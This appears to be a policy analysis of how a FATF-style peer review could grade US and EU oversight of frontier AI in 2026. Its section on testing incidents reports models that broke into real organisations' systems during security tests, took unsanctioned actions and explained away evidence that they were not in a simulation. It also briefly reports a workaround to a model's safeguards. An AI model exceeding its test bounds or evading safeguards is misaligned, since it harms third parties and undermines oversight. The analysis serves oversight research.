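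OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support its description. After seeing a competitor lose its main product in an afternoon, a developer will probably treat a government request as an instruction.

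A reasonable trial grade for American law is "partially compliant". California, New York and Illinois have binding rules on reporting incidents, but the federal framework is voluntary and unpublished, so it would not count as an enforceable rule. Export controls give the government a strong power to stop a model but don't require anyone to test one.

### Whether forceful action is an outcome

Making a company withdraw two models is an output. It is evidence of an outcome only if people were safer afterwards, and the two sides disagree about the facts needed to determine whether they were.

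The government imposed the export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the workaround exposed only routine defensive work, and that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. The controls closed a serious gap if Fox's account is right, but they removed very little danger if Anthropic's is, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same day.

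Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing unit, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI found both versions extraordinarily strong, which would suggest that the improvement was small. An assessor would want to read CAISI's own results, but in June officials reportedly told the unit to pause its public reports on models (Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal), so the public has only Anthropic's account of the tests.

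The effect on developers' conduct is easier to see. OpenAI staged a release it had planned to open to everyone, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. FATF asks whether supervision changes how banks behave, and on a similar question about AI developers the United States would get some credit for these changes. It would lose some for proportionality, because the controls also denied Mythos 5 for at least two weeks to the organisations that were using it for cyber defence.

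### What a refusal to disclose does to the grade

The White House finished its framework by early August and decided not to publish it, although an official said it was unclassified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, which their developers don't release for download, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to Semafor, companies outside the briefings might not opt in because they know too little about it.

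Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government produced 132 pages of records in September, but that they revealed very little. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that on October 30 the government withheld all 30 remaining records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Its grounds included national security and commercial confidentiality.

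FATF's burden-of-proof rule, which treats missing evidence as failure, shouldn't apply to this refusal, because the government refused a non-profit rather than a reviewer. FATF's assessors routinely see files that the public can't see. The United States might show foreign assessors its test results under a confidentiality agreement and earn a good grade.

It might also refuse them. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as unresolved. Under the executive order, developers give access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so even a willing government might need a developer's consent before showing test data to a foreign reviewer.

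The government's list of withheld records shows that the scheme was operating. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages sent to AI labs between June 25 and September 17 that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The list doesn't show how officials chose the partners, what their tests found, or whether a developer fixed anything as a result.

The public evidence seems to support a trial grade of "moderate" for American results. The grade would fall to "low" if the government gave assessors no more information than it has given Protect Democracy. FATF's scale would give the same "low" to a regime that assessors have watched fail, so an AI review should print the reason next to the grade.

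### European Union: law ahead of practice

The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. A legal review during that year could have recorded a nearly complete set of duties and missed that nobody could yet enforce them.

The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Because the AI Office can compel evidence, it has less excuse for lacking any when reviewers assess its results.

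The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models started on time. The reported delays to the AI Act mostly concern other rules. A package of amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). "Largely compliant" is therefore a fair trial grade for European law, which loses marks for missing technical standards and a lack of detail on testing.

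There is less evidence about results. The European Commission says the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. It calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August". They may work well, as bank supervisors also correct many problems without a fine. But to get credit for an outcome, the Office would have to show more than that the dialogues took place. It would have to show, for instance, that a provider added a test after a meeting in March and that the test caught a fault in May.

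The Office may also be understaffed. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

If the Commission supplied no evidence beyond dialogues, FATF's rule would produce a rating of "low". That rating would be provisional, because the Office has had its full powers only since August and nobody has formally asked it to prove anything. A single well-documented correction could justify "moderate".

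| | Trial grade for law | Trial grade for results | What would change the grade for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partially compliant | Moderate | Test records showing that the June controls removed a real danger (up); the same refusal to assessors as to Protect Democracy (down) |
| European Union | Largely compliant | Low, provisionally | Documented changes to models, tests or releases after the AI Office stepped in (up) |

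The American jurisdiction grades higher on results, and the other grades higher on paper compliance. But the American lead depends largely on one disputed intervention, and another team could reasonably give both jurisdictions a "low" on results.

Both cases also show why assessors shouldn't look only at laws about AI. The United States used export law. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, when it opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual images made with X's Grok tool.

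### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing on July 21 a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's cases are especially useful for a trial assessment because the company published dates.

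Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the company's first three cases. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic added a fourth case in September. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case in the table, from the British government's AI Security Institute.

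| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When they found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three cases | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting records for an outside investigator | August | September |
| British institute's test of Mythos 5 | Not stated by Anthropic | The institute | Not stated by Anthropic | August 4 |

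Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within three days of finding the first three cases and published after six days. But the earliest of those cases had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months, and the January case for at least six months. A regulator that recorded only the time from discovery to report would have given the company an excellent score.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the activity either. Before July, these cases could hardly have appeared in a regulator's log or a press database, so estimating unreported incidents by comparing the two would have given no hint of them. A search of stored test records found them, but the first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, missed the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Reviewers could therefore ask a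 developer what share of its test records it has searched, and have an outsider search a sample again.

Anthropic did not mention any regulator in its July account. It named the testing contractor, the package registry that one model had misused, and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), and said it had contacted the victims. Anthropic may have told officials privately. It may also have had no legal duty to tell them, since California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the first of these hacks. Soares (2026) pointed out that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect days after the first case became public.

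The British case is the exception because a public body ran the test and reported the problem itself. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten test runs, apparently in the same testing. It is a good sign that a government institute can find and disclose its own failures, though here it acted as a tester, not a regulator.

Companies also learnt from each other. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and urged other labs to do similar reviews. Reviewers should want something close to this, where one developer's failure leads another to find its own. But on the public evidence, governments deserve almost no credit for it. Halliday and colleagues distinguish between whether a goal was reached and whether the regime made a difference, so an assessor could write that American developers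 detected and shared serious faults in 2026 and still grade the oversight regime "low" on incidents.

The cases also show the danger of grading too soon. In July Anthropic called them closer to operational failures than failures of the models. After further experiments, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. An assessor who finished in July would have recommended better network settings, which would have helped, but would have missed the problem with the models. All four tests came from the same contractor, so assessors should also ask whether oversight covers the firms that build tests for developers.

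### Trade secrets and national security

A reviewer of AI oversight would need to see sensitive material, including developers' commercial information, details of dangerous capabilities, and governments' classified tests. Under the American order, the National Security Agency leads a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The agency seems very unlikely to give its benchmarks to a team that includes officials from a rival state.

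The usual remedy is a confidential annex. Assessors would publish the grade and as much of the reasoning as they safely could, and restrict the rest to some or all of the reviewing governments. Recent company practice suggests this could work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, read about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents and published their own analysis of the Hugging Face case on the day of OpenAI's technical report. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information. In the OpenAI case at least, the public got detailed conclusions drawn from private records.

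However, both companies invited their investigators, whereas a government would be letting in foreign officials. An annex also weakens other members' ability to challenge the assessors' reasoning, which is the main protection against a biased grade. The public couldn't distinguish a grade that depends mostly on secret evidence from a favour. Reviewers could limit the damage by marking each finding that relies on the annex and by letting at least two members with no stake in the result read it. If a government won't accept even that, assessors should fall back on the burden-of-proof rule.

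### Who could do the reviewing

If the United States and China reviewed each other, each would be inspecting a competitor's most valuable technology, and the country under review would have good reason to suspect espionage. Excluding each country from the other's review would solve this, but the reviews would lose the officials who probably know the most about supervising frontier developers.

The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied are well suited to supply reviewers, since none hosts a frontier developer. They are not neutral, because they buy American and Chinese models and several want their own AI industries. France, for example, would be an awkward choice to review a competitor of Mistral AI. But their interests differ, so a team from five of them would be harder to capture than a team from one.

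Reviewers' skill is a bigger problem than their neutrality. Four in five of the authorities that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so many of their staff have probably spent their careers on data protection or product safety. The few people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities are in demand at developers, testing institutes and regulators such as the AI Office. Taking them away from that work for long would weaken the regimes under review.

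Mixed review teams seem best. A six-person team might have two officials who know how regulators work, a lawyer, a security specialist and two technical experts from universities or independent evaluators. The technical experts would need to declare who pays them and who gives them access, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's invitations may hesitate to embarrass that developer. The total burden need not be large. If six people spent four weeks a year reviewing each of ten jurisdictions, the reviews would take 240 person-weeks a year, or about five full-time jobs.

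### Keeping up with the models

METR found that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The table shows how much the horizon would grow over some of the intervals in a FATF review if the trend held.

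| Interval | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (from the visit to Canada to the adoption of its report) | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 18 months (a complete review) | 5 | 32 times |
| 6 years (a full cycle) | 20 | About a million times |

The last row shows that a six-year cycle would be indefensible even if progress slowed a great deal. With a doubling time of one year, the horizon would still grow 64-fold between reviews. The row is not a forecast, since few trends continue for 20 doublings. The horizon also measures models rather than oversight. A regulator's legal powers and budget change much more slowly, so assessors could review them in full every few years and reopen a legal grade when a government changes the rules.

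Results need a quicker check, which could be a short yearly review of a few indicators, such as incidents found, faults corrected and tests done before internal use. It wouldn't repeat the legal analysis, so it would cost less than a full review, and it would give countries less time to make their systems look better than they are. But a review on a fixed date can be badly timed. Assessors who visited in May 2026 would have found no American framework, no export controls on models and no European enforcement powers, and they wouldn't have known about the break-ins that had already happened. By September their report would have been badly out of date.

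Event-triggered reviews would deal with this. FATF already has a weak version, since its Plenary can ask for a report when a country's performance falls sharply between evaluations. The trigger would be hard to choose. Between June 12 and August 4, 2026, at least four events might have qualified: the export controls and the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. A small secretariat couldn't run four reviews in eight weeks, so the threshold would have to be high, or one review would have to cover several related incidents.

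A trigger can also discourage disclosure. Anthropic looked for its own incidents and published them. If publishing had brought foreign assessors to Washington, officials might have pressed the company to stay quiet. Reviewers could reduce this risk by also starting reviews when victims, independent evaluators or other governments report incidents, and by counting prompt self-reporting in a country's favour. They should also produce two reports. The first, within about a month, would establish what happened, who knew and who was warned. In the second, perhaps six months later, reviewers would judge the causes and decide whether to change the grade. By then, the developer may have changed its initial explanation.
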